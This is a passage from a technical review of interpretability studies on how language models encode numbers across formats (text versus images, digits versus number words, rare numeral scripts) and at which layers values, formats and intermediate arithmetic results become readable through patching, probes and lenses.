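Yuan and Su take the second row as evidence that these ten directions carry the reasoning from one form to another. But since both runs contain the same problem, a perfect transfer and a patch that does nothing would both score 100%. This is why the random directions score highest. Yuan and Su reply that the ten directions matter because deleting them changes the output. That shows the directions have some causal role, but not that the patch transferred anything from the other form.

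A better experiment would use different numbers in the two runs. If a prose problem about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 went into a mathematical prompt about 48 and 20, the answer should change from 4 to 6. The reported result can't show such a change, so it doesn't support the fourth claim. The printed confidence intervals are also a problem, because all five lie entirely below their estimates.

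Replacing the whole state preserved 65% to 73% of the top tokens from English to mathematical notation, but only 16% to 22% from English to code. Yuan and Su attribute the gap to the difference between describing reasoning and giving a procedure for it. The gap could also arise because the patch replaced the state at the end of a finished text, and what normally follows a Python function looks very different from what follows a sentence or a formula.

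### The same answer from text and from images

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed causal comparison of two formats. It tests Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model that accepts both text and images, on additions and subtractions with numbers from 0 to 99, presented either as text or as a picture of black digits on a white background. For example, the model can reach 52 from "17 + 35" in text or from a picture of "91 − 39". Both formats contain digits, so the comparison is between tokens and pixels and doesn't include number words.

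The method extends activation patching from one direction to 22:

1. Take the hidden state at layer 43, at the last position before the answer. At this point it should represent the result, so the same number can be compared across different calculations.
2. Find the directions that control the answer. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with 22 random perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$. It adjusts them until swapping the state's coordinates along them also swaps the answers of two runs, without changing the model's weights. For a target state $h_b$ and a source state $h_d$, the swap is
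$$h'_b = h_b + R\,R^\top (h_d - h_b).$$
3. Repeat this separately for addition and subtraction in text and in images. With its own directions, each of the four conditions produced the complete intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases.
4. Use the directions learned from text to swap answers between two image prompts, and the reverse. No hidden state moves from text to image in this step, only the choice of directions. The score is the effect as a share of what the image's own directions achieve, after subtracting the effect of random directions from both.
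5. For many changes of answer, such as 52 to 71, record the change in the 22 coordinates in text, $\Delta z_T$, and in images, $\Delta z_I$. Then find the rotation $Q$ and the scale $\alpha$ that minimise
$$\sum \lVert \Delta z_I - \alpha Q\,\Delta z_T \rVert^2.$$
6. On new problems, convert a change measured in text with $\alpha Q$, add it along the image's own directions, and see whether the answer changes as intended.

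The table gives the recovered share of the effect, in percent, when the operation stays the same.

| Transfer | Directions reused | Rotation | Rotation and scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, addition | 30.3 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 88.9 |
| Text to image, subtraction | 53.4 | 81.1 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Image to text, addition | 59.9 | 70.4 | 95.0 | 100.1 |
| Image to text, subtraction | 69.2 | 82.8 | 93.2 | 97.0 |
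| Average | 53.2 | 71.8 | 91.4 | 96.3 |

In their conclusion, Juan and colleagues compare the 91.4% with 45.5% for direct reuse. The 45.5% covers all eight pairings of text with images, including four in which the operation also changes. Those four reached 80.7% after fitting, so the average over all eight rose from 45.5% to about 86%.

Direct reuse tests the second claim causally, and it works only partly. Reusing directions between addition and subtraction in the same format recovered 77.3%, so switching from text to images matters more than switching operations. Some reuse was likely anyway, because all four conditions use the same unembedding and answer with the same ten digits.

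DAS can describe the same 22-dimensional space with many different sets of directions, so the researchers would need a rotation to convert between text and image coordinates even if both formats used an identical space. The near-total failure without the rotation (0.6% with scaling alone) is therefore not evidence about the model. The evidence that text and images use partly different directions comes from step 4. Step 6 also has an advantage over step 4, since it uses the directions that DAS found for the destination format.

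The rotation does establish a correspondence between changes in text and changes in images. One fixed conversion turns the change from 52 to 71 in text into a change that works in images, and it does this for problems that were not used to fit it. Changes in images were about 0.65 times as large as in text. Applying two conversions in sequence, from text to images and then from addition to subtraction, recovered 79.9%, almost as much as one conversion fitted for both at once. This is much stronger evidence for the third claim than a plot, because the intervention changes the answer. The fourth claim would require the change from text to work in an image prompt without conversion.

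Shared digits in the output could still explain the correspondence. All four conditions are about to write a digit, and their states might match only in the directions that choose it. Juan and colleagues therefore split the 22 directions into nine that can affect the relative scores of the ten digits and 13 that cannot, at least not directly. (Ten digits need only nine directions, because only the differences between their scores matter.)

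They fitted rotations for the 13 directions on 80 of the numbers and tested them on the other 20. The converted state was closest to the right number in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% after shuffling the labels. Knowing only the last digit would give about 45%, so the 13 directions must contain more than the last digit. But 13 random directions with no direct effect on the digit scores reached 38.3%, which means much of this information is spread widely through the hidden state. In a second model, Ministral-3-14B, the figures were 93% and 72%.

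Swapping the 13 directions alone produced the intended answer in only 3% to 6% of cases. Their effect appeared one digit later. When the nine directions came from 52 and the 13 from 57, the model wrote 57 in 69% of cases, compared with 80% for a normal swap of all 22. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model works out the whole answer in advance and keeps it in these directions while it writes the first digit.

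Another test combined 52 with 67. The most frequent result was 57, with the tens digit from the nine directions and the units digit from the 13. So although the 13 directions contain information about the whole number, the model used them mainly to choose the next digit in this test. The result could reflect a plan for writing "5" and then "2", which would be specific to digit notation rather than to the quantity. Asking for the same answers in words would test this, because "fifty-two" also begins with the tens but the model would have to choose from different tokens.

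The periodic features from addition experiments don't explain the correspondence. In Gemma, the 11 directions best aligned with periodic features recovered only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. For addition results, the planes containing the text and image circles overlapped by less than 1% on average. Each format had its own circles, so at least in Gemma, finding a period-10 circle in two formats would not mean that they share it.

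### Rare scripts and unfamiliar punctuation

If a model converted every numeral into one abstract code before calculating, its accuracy should hardly depend on the notation. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the usual digits and in 20 other numeral systems, including Devanagari, Thai and Khmer, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average with the other numerals, depending on the model.

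When asked to rewrite such numerals in ordinary digits, the same four models had average accuracies of 77% to 92%. If a model reads each number correctly 92% of the time, it should read both numbers in a problem correctly about 85% of the time. Misreading of the kind this test detects would therefore explain only a small part of the drop.

Tokenization contributes, since accuracy was lower in scripts that need more tokens per digit. But in a regression that controlled for this and excluded Gemini and the five hardest scripts, the odds of a correct answer were still much lower for every remaining script than for ordinary digits. They were 3.6 times lower for Perso-Arabic digits and about 35 times lower for Chinese numerals.

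A list showing which symbol stands for which digit helped most. Writing the word for the operation in a matching language also helped, while naming the script in the prompt didn't. Reddy and colleagues say that the helpful prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but in their regression the most effective prompt raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only 1.8.

Changes in punctuation reduced accuracy less. The models mostly handled unusual separators when they could answer in any format. Accuracy was lowest when they had to reproduce the European style, as in 922.436,38, and two worked examples raised performance on the unusual formats by 20% to 60%. These failures are poor evidence about the model's number code because the notation is ambiguous, and a model can represent both possible values perfectly and still choose the wrong one. For example, "4.359" means four thousand three hundred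 and fifty-nine in the European style but a little over four in the American style.

Models could fail on rare scripts and still have a shared code for numbers. In McCloskey's theory, conversion into or out of the abstract code can fail while calculation remains intact. Reddy and colleagues tuned the randomness of the output to help the models produce rare digits, which suggests that the models had to answer in the rare script. Some errors may therefore have occurred when the models wrote the answer.

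Timing is another possible explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J copy the addends to the end of the prompt. If a model recognised a Khmer 7 as seven only after this copying, the addition would start without that value, even though the model could still convert the numeral when asked to do only that. The results also fit a model with no shared code for these scripts, in which translation is a separate skill that arithmetic doesn't use.

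Patching could distinguish between these explanations, which accuracy alone can't do. Researchers could replace the hidden state of a Devanagari 7 with that of an ordinary 7 at successive layers. If the answer became correct, the fault would lie in how the model reads the script, and the last layer at which the patch worked would be the point by which the value has to be available. Llama-3.3-70B is the obvious candidate, because it is the only one of the four large models with public weights, and most of the smaller open models that Reddy and colleagues tested could hardly convert the rare scripts.

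## The layers at which digits or words are chosen

To continue "5 + 3 =", a model has to compute the sum and choose a format for it, and it could do either first. If the prompt says "answer in words", the model could choose the word format before computing the sum. If the prompt leaves the format open, the model could compute the sum about halfway through its layers and choose between "8" and "eight" near the end.

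### Value, format and token

Three events can fall at different depths, and researchers date each with a different tool:

- The value becomes readable at the first layer where a probe recovers the answer to problems left out of its fitting.
- The format becomes fixed at the first layer where patching the hidden state into a run that calls for the other format changes how that run writes its answer.
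- The exact token takes the lead at the first layer where a lens ranks it above every other token.

One paper may therefore place "the answer" in the middle layers and another near the end without any disagreement between them.

A lens also gives rough evidence about the first two events. If $p_\ell(\text{8})$ and $p_\ell(\text{eight})$ are the probabilities in the readout at layer $\ell$, then

$$V_\ell = p_\ell(\text{8}) + p_\ell(\text{eight}), \qquad D_\ell = \frac{p_\ell(\text{8})}{V_\ell}$$

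measure the support for the value and the digit's share of it. The probability of the exact token is the product $V_\ell D_\ell$. Suppose the value has 60% at some layer, split evenly between the two formats, and the wrong digit "7" has 35% (invented figures). Then "7" leads the readout, although eight has far more support than seven. A study that tracks only the correct digit can therefore date the answer too late.

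On some prompts the answer takes a non-monotonic path: one form of it rises in rank, leads the other form for several layers, and then gives way to it. The value stays the same throughout. With invented ranks, such a path would look like this:

| Layer | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "eight" | 300 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Rank of "8" | 500 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

If "7" had led at layer 24 instead, the readout would have changed in value as well as format. If "8" and "eight" had risen together until "8" pulled ahead, the path would show a late choice between formats, but no stage at which the word led.

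### Digits and number words in Llama-3

Wu and colleagues compared digits and number words in Llama-3, using 1,123 equations with the last number missing, such as "8=5+", where the model should write 3. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the state at the "+" and recorded the log probabilities of the answer as a digit ("3") and as a word ("three"). The two were similar until about layer 25 of 32, and after that the digit dominated.

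This is weaker than the claim that the model first thinks in words, because on average the word never had a clear lead. The same paper does report a non-monotonic path for language. When Llama-3 read 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a substantially higher probability than the Chinese word from layer 17 to layer 31. Similarly, after a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and", as an English sentence might continue, and its last layers favoured the next item.

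Equal probabilities are also hard to interpret. In early layers, the digit and the word can have equal probabilities because the lens can't decode either. An average over 1,123 equations could also combine some where the word was more probable with others where the digit was. Layer 25 is a reasonable estimate of where the digit becomes more probable than the word in the readout, but the curves don't establish what happened in earlier layers.

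A second analysis by Wu and colleagues also supports the idea of a stage in words. They used principal component analysis to find the plane in which the unembedding rows of 20 number tokens, ten digits and ten words, vary most. Then they projected the hidden states for 100 of the equations onto this plane, layer by layer. In the middle layers, the projected states passed through the region occupied by the number words.

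As with Hu and colleagues' plots, though, two dimensions can't show whether the states are close to the words in the full space. Even a state with no information about numbers projects to some point on the plane. The obvious check is to project the path of sentences unrelated to numbers. If that path also passes through the region of the words, the plot provides little evidence about arithmetic.

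### From a readable sum to a leading token

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, identified the layers at which two of the three events occur in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved 97% of additions with one to six digits. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ", and all measurements used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The accuracy of linear probes for the sum was near baseline up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19. The accuracy of probes for whether a column produces a carry followed almost the same pattern across layers.

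The correct token first reached the top of the logit lens ranking later, between layers 23 and 31, in a test on 1,000 sums with three-digit answers (each a single token in Llama-3). The paper's results give layer 30 as the most common, with 45% of the sums, but its analysis puts the peak at layer 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise found that some layers in GPT-J build the helix for the sum and later ones turn it into scores for tokens.

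Yan's sum probes leave it uncertain at which layer the full value becomes readable, because they used narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509. The ten sums in such a range differ only in their last digit, so a probe could succeed using the remainder modulo 10 alone. When Yan trained probes for the hundreds, tens and units of three-digit sums, accuracy reached a high, stable level only after about layer 28. By that measure, the complete value becomes readable at about the same depth as its token becomes the highest-ranked.

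Probes at such late layers may also be detecting the choice of token, since the model's state just before it produces "512" has to differ from its state just before "612". The hundreds probe trained on addition was more than 80% accurate at its best layer on multiplication and 60% to 70% accurate on subtraction. That could mean the model represents results similarly across operations, or only that it writes them with the same tokens.

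Yan looked only for the correct digit token, so we don't know whether a number word such as "five" ranked highly between layers 19 and 30.

### The middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the J-lens to divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three regions. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. The readouts are noisy until about layer 38, carry abstract content from there to about layer 92, and then shift to the next token.

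Several measurements put the boundaries in roughly the same places:

- The readout's top tokens almost never match the model's next token in the early layers. The match improves slowly through the middle region and then jumps in the last few layers.
- The scores stand out from noise only after about a third of the depth. Before that, no small group of tokens scores far above the rest.
- In the middle region, the same token tends to stay on top from one text position to the next, as a topic would. In the last layers, the top token changes with each position.

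All three come from the J-lens, so the early region may appear empty only because the J-lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues checked this without a lens. They blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country until the blend crossed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, regardless of whether the J-lens works in earlier layers.

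The upper boundary matters more for the choice between digits and words. The J-lens necessarily favours the next token at the last layer, so the informative result is how late the shift to the next token occurs. In Llama-3, which has 32 layers, 92% of the depth would be about layer 29, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the digit pulled ahead at layer 25. The comparison is crude because the models, prompts and lenses all differ.

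In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, a single readout contains both digits and number words. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and applied the J-lens at the line break after a 40-character line. Early readouts contained "lines", "sentence" and "length". In the middle layers, the leading number was "forty", and "39", "41", "43", "fifty" and "thirty" also appeared. These readouts alone do not show whether the model uses the count.

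The model was reading at that point, so it didn't have to pick a format for writing a number. The mixture therefore fits a state that holds an approximate value of forty without a settled way of writing it. But the vocabulary could also produce some of the mixture. The J-lens can show only single tokens, and the nearest numbers to forty with one-word names are thirty and fifty. The value 41 could therefore appear only in digits, if at all, whichever format the model favored.

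The vocabulary is a poor explanation for "forty" itself, since a model with tokens for "39" and "41" presumably has one for "40". Gurnee and colleagues don't list "40" among the candidates, so the word apparently outranked the digits in this readout, although the evidence is one line of text in one model.

### Choosing a script or a language

Research on scripts has gone further in identifying the layers at which the written form is chosen, because many languages have more than one. Hindi speakers, for example, write in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The meaning and pronunciation are the same in both scripts, much as "8" and "eight" have the same value.

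*RomanLens* found that the middle layers of language models often favour a word's spelling in Latin letters before the last layers produce it in the right script. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, looked for this pattern in transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, layers 20 to 40 favoured the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va", and Devanagari characters later replaced them. This is a non-monotonic path by the definition above. In Llama-3.1-8B, Latin fragments also led at some steps in the last ten layers for each of five target scripts.

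The researchers then looked for the components that determine the script. Using 50 pairs of Hindi sentences, each pair written in both scripts, they patched one attention head at a time from the Devanagari run into the Latin run. Five heads in layers 20 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest effects. Patching these five together at the first token alone switched the output to Devanagari in 36% of cases, and patching them throughout the answer switched it every time. Smaller subsets and randomly chosen heads failed to switch the script.

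In the opposite direction, many heads contributed a little and no small group stood out. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that Latin script is the model's default and that a few late heads switch it to another script. Numbers might work similarly, with either digits or words as the default and a few heads switching to the other format. Researchers could test this the same way, by patching heads between prompts that call for "8" and prompts that call for "eight".

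The probes in the same paper are weaker evidence about timing. They distinguished Devanagari from Latin text almost perfectly in later layers but were near chance in early ones. The early result is odd because the two scripts use different tokens, so a probe should be able to distinguish them even from the embeddings.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used the logit lens to track the output language across layers during translation. When a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words (such as "the") rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. These totals show which language the readout favours,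 not whether it contains the right word, so they are closer to the format event than to the value event.

The intermediate form also depends on a model's training. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to translation in three models. On translations from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B favoured English until its final layers. A version of Llama-2 with extra training in Chinese favoured Chinese through most of its layers. Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mix of 23 languages, showed several languages, including Japanese, in layers 20 to 27, although English remained the strongest.

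Trinley and colleagues also found that the requested output language influenced these readouts more than the input language did. Across 54 translation tasks, 12 of 13 languages showed a significant change in probability when they were the output language, and 7 of 13 did when they were the input language. Experiments with numbers should therefore vary the formats of the question and the answer separately, whereas Wu and colleagues' equations used digits for both.

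### Whether the lens produces the pattern

Number words could appear in a readout even if the model never represents a number in words. One possible cause is the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens, most likely frequent ones.

Wu and colleagues met this problem in another experiment, on the roles that people play in a sentence. Llama-3's readouts nearly always gave the highest probability to "agent", whoever the sentence was about. Once they subtracted each word's average probability, the correct role came out on top. The same correction for numbers would be

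$$s_\ell(v) = \log p_\ell(v \mid x) - \operatorname*{average}_{x'} \log p_\ell(v \mid x'),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ runs over prompts with other answers. A constant preference for "three" would cancel out, and only the part that depends on the answer would remain.

The arithmetic experiment compared the log probabilities of the digit and the word directly, without correcting for a bias towards either. "3" may well be more frequent than "three" in the training text, which would bias the comparison towards the digit. Removing that bias would put the word ahead in the middle layers. If the bias instead favours the word, removing it would put the digit ahead much earlier than layer 25.

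Similar embeddings are another possible cause. If the unembedding rows for "3" and "three" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 (an invented figure), a state equal to the row for "3" gives a logit of 1 to the digit and 0.6 to the word. The word would then rank highly, though still behind the digit, even in a model that works only in digits. Similarity alone can therefore explain why both forms appear together, but not why they score equally or why the word leads. For the word to match or overtake the digit, the state must contain something that favours the word, or the lens must be biased towards it.

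The logit lens may be unsuited to middle layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) used three methods to estimate the language of the middle layers on open-ended prompts. The raw logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but that may only reflect its training on the final output. The third method, which used hidden states instead of token probabilities, also favoured the language of the task. That agreement makes the tuned lens result harder to dismiss and weakens the case for an intermediate stage in English.

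Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on the same prompts to Sonnet 4.5, and the layer at which the answer seemed to appear depended on the lens. On a question whose answer was "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost entirely through its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so its early predictions reflect what usually comes next.

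The J-lens may also be biased toward one format, depending on the texts in its average. If writers in those texts tend to spell out rough quantities, the average could tie a quantity more closely to "forty" than to "40". One way to check is to compute one J-lens from prose and another from tables or code, then compare their readouts for the same line of 40 characters. Gurnee and colleagues varied the texts in the average and saw no meaningful improvement, but they measured how often the lens recovered a concept, not which format it was biased toward.

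Interventions provide evidence against a pure artefact, at least for languages. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, activation patching identified the same layers as the logit lens, with Latin script and English starting at layer 16 and other scripts at layer 24. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and saw the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "big" with the one for "long", the Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer passes through English, because the English direction might overlap with the one for 大, as the rows for "3" and "three" might.

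### Patching value and format separately

A more decisive test changes the value and the requested format independently and asks which of them a patch carries at each layer. Take a target prompt with worked examples in digits that ends in "4 + 2 =", so that the answer is "6". Take a source prompt with worked examples in words that ends in "5 + 3 =", so that the answer is "eight". Copy the hidden state at the last position from the source to the target, one layer at a time. Four answers are possible:

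| Answer after the patch | Value comes from | Format comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | target | target |
| six | target | source |
| 8 | source | target |
| eight | source | source |

A patch in the first layers should leave the answer as "6", because later layers still collect the numbers and the format from earlier positions in the target prompt. A patch near the end should change the answer to "eight". If a patch at a layer in between gives "six", the state there already contains the format but not yet the sum, whereas "8" would mean that the sum comes first.

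*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) ran this test on translation. The source and target prompts asked for different concepts in different languages, such as one word in Italian and another in Chinese. The output changed in two steps:

| Patched layers | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Target concept in the target language |
| 12–16 | Target concept in the source language |
| 16–31 | Source concept in the source language |

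The model therefore fixed the output language by about layer 12 and the concept by about layer 16. The equivalent for numbers would be selecting number words rather than digits before computing the sum.

This result also shows that a model can choose a format many layers before that format appears in a readout. It is consistent with Trinley and colleagues' finding that Chinese tokens appeared only in the final layers of Llama 3.1-8B. A hidden state can hold the information "write this in Chinese" for many layers before any Chinese token ranks first. Similarly, the digit's rise after layer 25 in Wu and colleagues' experiment may be where Llama-3 applies a choice it made much earlier.

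For numbers, the test could be cleaner with sources that differ from the target in one respect only. A source with digits and a different sum shows when the state carries the value, and a source with words and the same sum shows when it carries the format. Researchers could then average the effect of format over many numbers,

$$f_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{n} \big[h_\ell(\text{words}, n) - h_\ell(\text{digits}, n)\big],$$

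and add $f_\ell$ to the state for a number left out of the average. If "6" becomes "six", the model stores format separately from value at that layer. If the vector works only for the numbers that went into it, the two are entangled. *Separating Tongue from Thought* poses the same pair of hypotheses for concepts and languages.

The position of the patch also matters. *RomanLens* (2025) adopts a version that patches the word to be translated, instead of the end of the prompt, at one layer and all later ones. This can introduce a new concept while the rest of the prompt still determines the output language. The same approach would work for numbers with a prompt that converts digits into words ("3 → three, 5 → five, 7 →"), which requires no arithmetic. A patch at the "7" could change the value without changing the requested format.

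One useful control is a patch from "5 + 1 =" into "4 + 2 =", which should not change the output because only the operands differ. Another is to include prompts that ask a question in words but request the answer in digits, which would separate the effect of the question's format from that of the answer's format. The answers also need to be single tokens at the same position.

No version of this test for digits and number words seems to have been published. In the closest experiment, Wu and colleagues steered models on equations written in digits, using a vector taken from equations written in words. The answers stayed in digits, as we would expect if subtracting one word-format state from another had cancelled the format. But the researchers changed only the value, and at only one layer in each model, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer a model chooses between digits and words.

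## Whether intermediate readouts show the steps of a calculation

A person working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 would usually add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. Suppose a language model writes only the answer, and a lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. Inferring that the model computed the answer in these steps assumes that each number in the readout is a value the model has computed, that values become readable in the order the model computes them, and that the model uses 21 to get 42 and 42 to get 49.

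Gurnee and colleagues report such a case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completed correctly, and tracked the J-lens ranks of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, at the last token. None of the three numbers appeared in the readouts for roughly the first third of the layers, where the J-lens is noisy anyway. Their ranks then rose together through the early middle layers and separated at about depth 71 out of 100, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

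The eight-point gap between 21 and 42 is only two samples wide, because the 25 evenly spaced layers sampled are about four points apart.

### A calculation behind another task

In this example the model is about to write 49, so 49 must rank first in the readout by the end, however the model arrived at it. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a case where the model never writes the result. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", then applied the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly".

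The readout first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and then "seven". The words "answer" and "equals" also appeared. In the last layers, the readout switched to "edly", the token that completes "crookedly".

Neither number appears in the expression, and neither was a candidate for the next token, so "nine" and "seven" can't have been copied from the prompt or prepared as the next word. This is clearer evidence than the first example that a readout can contain the results of arithmetic the model doesn't write out. Both numbers also appeared as words, although the expression was in digits.

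It is weaker evidence about when the calculation took place. The model had read the whole expression before it began copying, so it could have worked out the answer at an earlier token and retrieved it at "ook". Across many such expressions, the result ranked first in the readout on a substantial share of trials when the prompt told the model to think about the expression, and almost never when the prompt didn't mention it. Merely mentioning the expression worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. A trial counted as a success if the target number ranked first at any layer and any position, so these results don't show how often an intermediate value came before it.

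A variant with two background tasks suggests that the arithmetic takes up some capacity during the copying. When the model also had to concentrate on citrus fruits, fruit words appeared at the token "ook" and the result of the arithmetic at "on". The two rarely appeared at the same token, and the result ranked near the top somewhere in the copied text in 72% of trials, down from 95%. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as an ongoing computation that excludes other content, but retrieving a finished answer might also exclude it.

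### What a number in the readout stands for

A number can become more probable in a readout just because the model has recognised an arithmetic problem. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. The prompts had the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and every number was a single token. On a set of 500 larger additions, of which the model solved 79%, number tokens began to take up more of the probability around layer 9. But the highly ranked numbers in the readouts after the MLPs had little relation to the correct sum until about layer 35, and the correct sum gained most of its probability in the last layer.

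For more than 20 layers, the readouts contained numbers that were neither the answer nor, as far as anyone can tell, steps towards it. This stretch was shorter for easier sums. When no number exceeded 99, the answer appeared as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first from about layers 32 to 34 onward.

If 42 and 49 in the Opus example were already climbing before 21 reached first place, their early rise probably doesn't mean that the model had computed them, because every two-digit number may climb at that depth. A control would be to plot the rank of an unrelated number, such as 38, alongside the other three. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) plots a similar control, comparing the ranks of intermediate, final and random tokens on problems such as (6 − 4) + 5. It uses a depth-recurrent transformer, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times.

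The 42 might also have been a rough estimate of 49. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the top predictions after the attention part of layer 28 were already about the right size, well before the exact answer emerged. An estimate that improves from layer to layer could pass through 42 by coincidence. Readouts alone can't rule this out, but replacing the 42 with another number can, because the model should add 7 to the new number only if the 42 was an intermediate value.

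The tokenizer can make the readout ambiguous as well. In a model with one token per digit, such as Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2, the three values would look like this:

| Value | First token with one token per digit | Other numbers with the same first token |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | the multiplier 2, and 20 to 29 |
| 42 | 4 | the addend 4, and the answer 49 |
| 49 | 4 | the addend 4, and the intermediate value 42 |

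A readout of "2" followed by "4" would fit the expected steps, but it would also fit a model that was only attending to the numbers in the prompt. The last step, from 42 to 49, wouldn't show up because both numbers begin with "4". Including number words wouldn't help, because "forty-two" and "forty-nine" both begin with "forty".

The ambiguity probably doesn't affect the Claude result. Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere project parts of a model onto tokens for every sum from 000 to 999, which suggests that Claude has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits. But the ambiguity matters for anyone who repeats the experiment on a model that tokenizes each digit separately. One solution is to choose a problem whose calculated values begin with digits that don't occur in the problem. In (28 + 4) × 2 + 8, for example, these values are 32, 64 and 72, which begin with 3, 6 and 7.

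A lens that handles longer expressions would be more general, and Gurnee and colleagues built one, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states at the end of passages that stop just before it, then compared that average with those for other words. For unspoken concepts of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens became much worse with length. Researchers could build a template for "42" in Qwen2.5 in the same way. However, the template lens sometimes showed the answer too early and missed the intermediate concepts, which would be a serious fault when studying the steps of a calculation.

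### Intermediate values in thousands of problems

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, measured how often an intermediate value appears at all. They wrote 8,547 expressions, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", each with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operations of different precedence. Some had parentheses, and all values, including the intermediate ones, were positive whole numbers. Llama 3.2-3B answered 4,401 of them correctly, and the analysis covers only these.

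At each layer, the researchers checked whether the intermediate value was among the ten highest-ranked tokens of the logit lens. They accepted several forms of the number, so "11", "eleven" and "eleventh" would all count as 11. The results pool these forms, so they don't show whether the word tends to appear at earlier layers than the digits.

The intermediate value was the top token at some layer in 2,799 of the 4,401 problems, or 63.6%. It appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. In every case it became the top token only after the MLP part of the layer, which agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that MLPs build the sum in GPT-J.

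Some of these hits may be accidental, because the numbers are so small. The intermediate value is 4 in 4 × 1 + 5 and 3 in 6 / 2 + 3, and both are already in the prompt. Baeumel and colleagues found that the numbers being added in a sum appear in readouts at the last token. The first addend topped the readout after some attention layer in 49% of their problems, and the second in 45%, but neither did so after any MLP layer. The intermediate values topped the readout after MLPs, which is evidence against their being copied from the prompt if Llama behaves like GPT-NeoX.

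The 63.6% would be easier to interpret alongside two other rates. One is the rate for the intermediate value that a model would get by doing the operations in the wrong order, which is 5 for 2 + 3 × 3. The other is the rate in the 4,146 problems that the model got wrong, where the intermediate value should be missing or incorrect more often if it is a step towards the answer.

In the remaining 36.4% of problems, the model answered correctly even though the intermediate value never ranked first in the readout. The model may have reached the answer in another way, or the logit lens may have missed the value. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate value at each layer. The probe did well from the first layer, about 16 layers before the lens first showed the value.

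That doesn't mean the model had done the calculation by then. If the intermediate value is $a + b$, a linear probe can read the two addends and add them itself. Even multiplication is easy to approximate for small numbers. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, the best linear guess is

$$ab \approx 5a + 5b - 25,$$

which explains 88% of the variance in the product. A probe that knew the two factors but had no access to their product could reach an R² of 0.88. So the probe may have detected the ingredients in the early layers and the lens the result in the later ones. A better test would ask whether the probe's accuracy rises above what it could achieve from the operands alone, and at which layer.

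### When a value becomes readable

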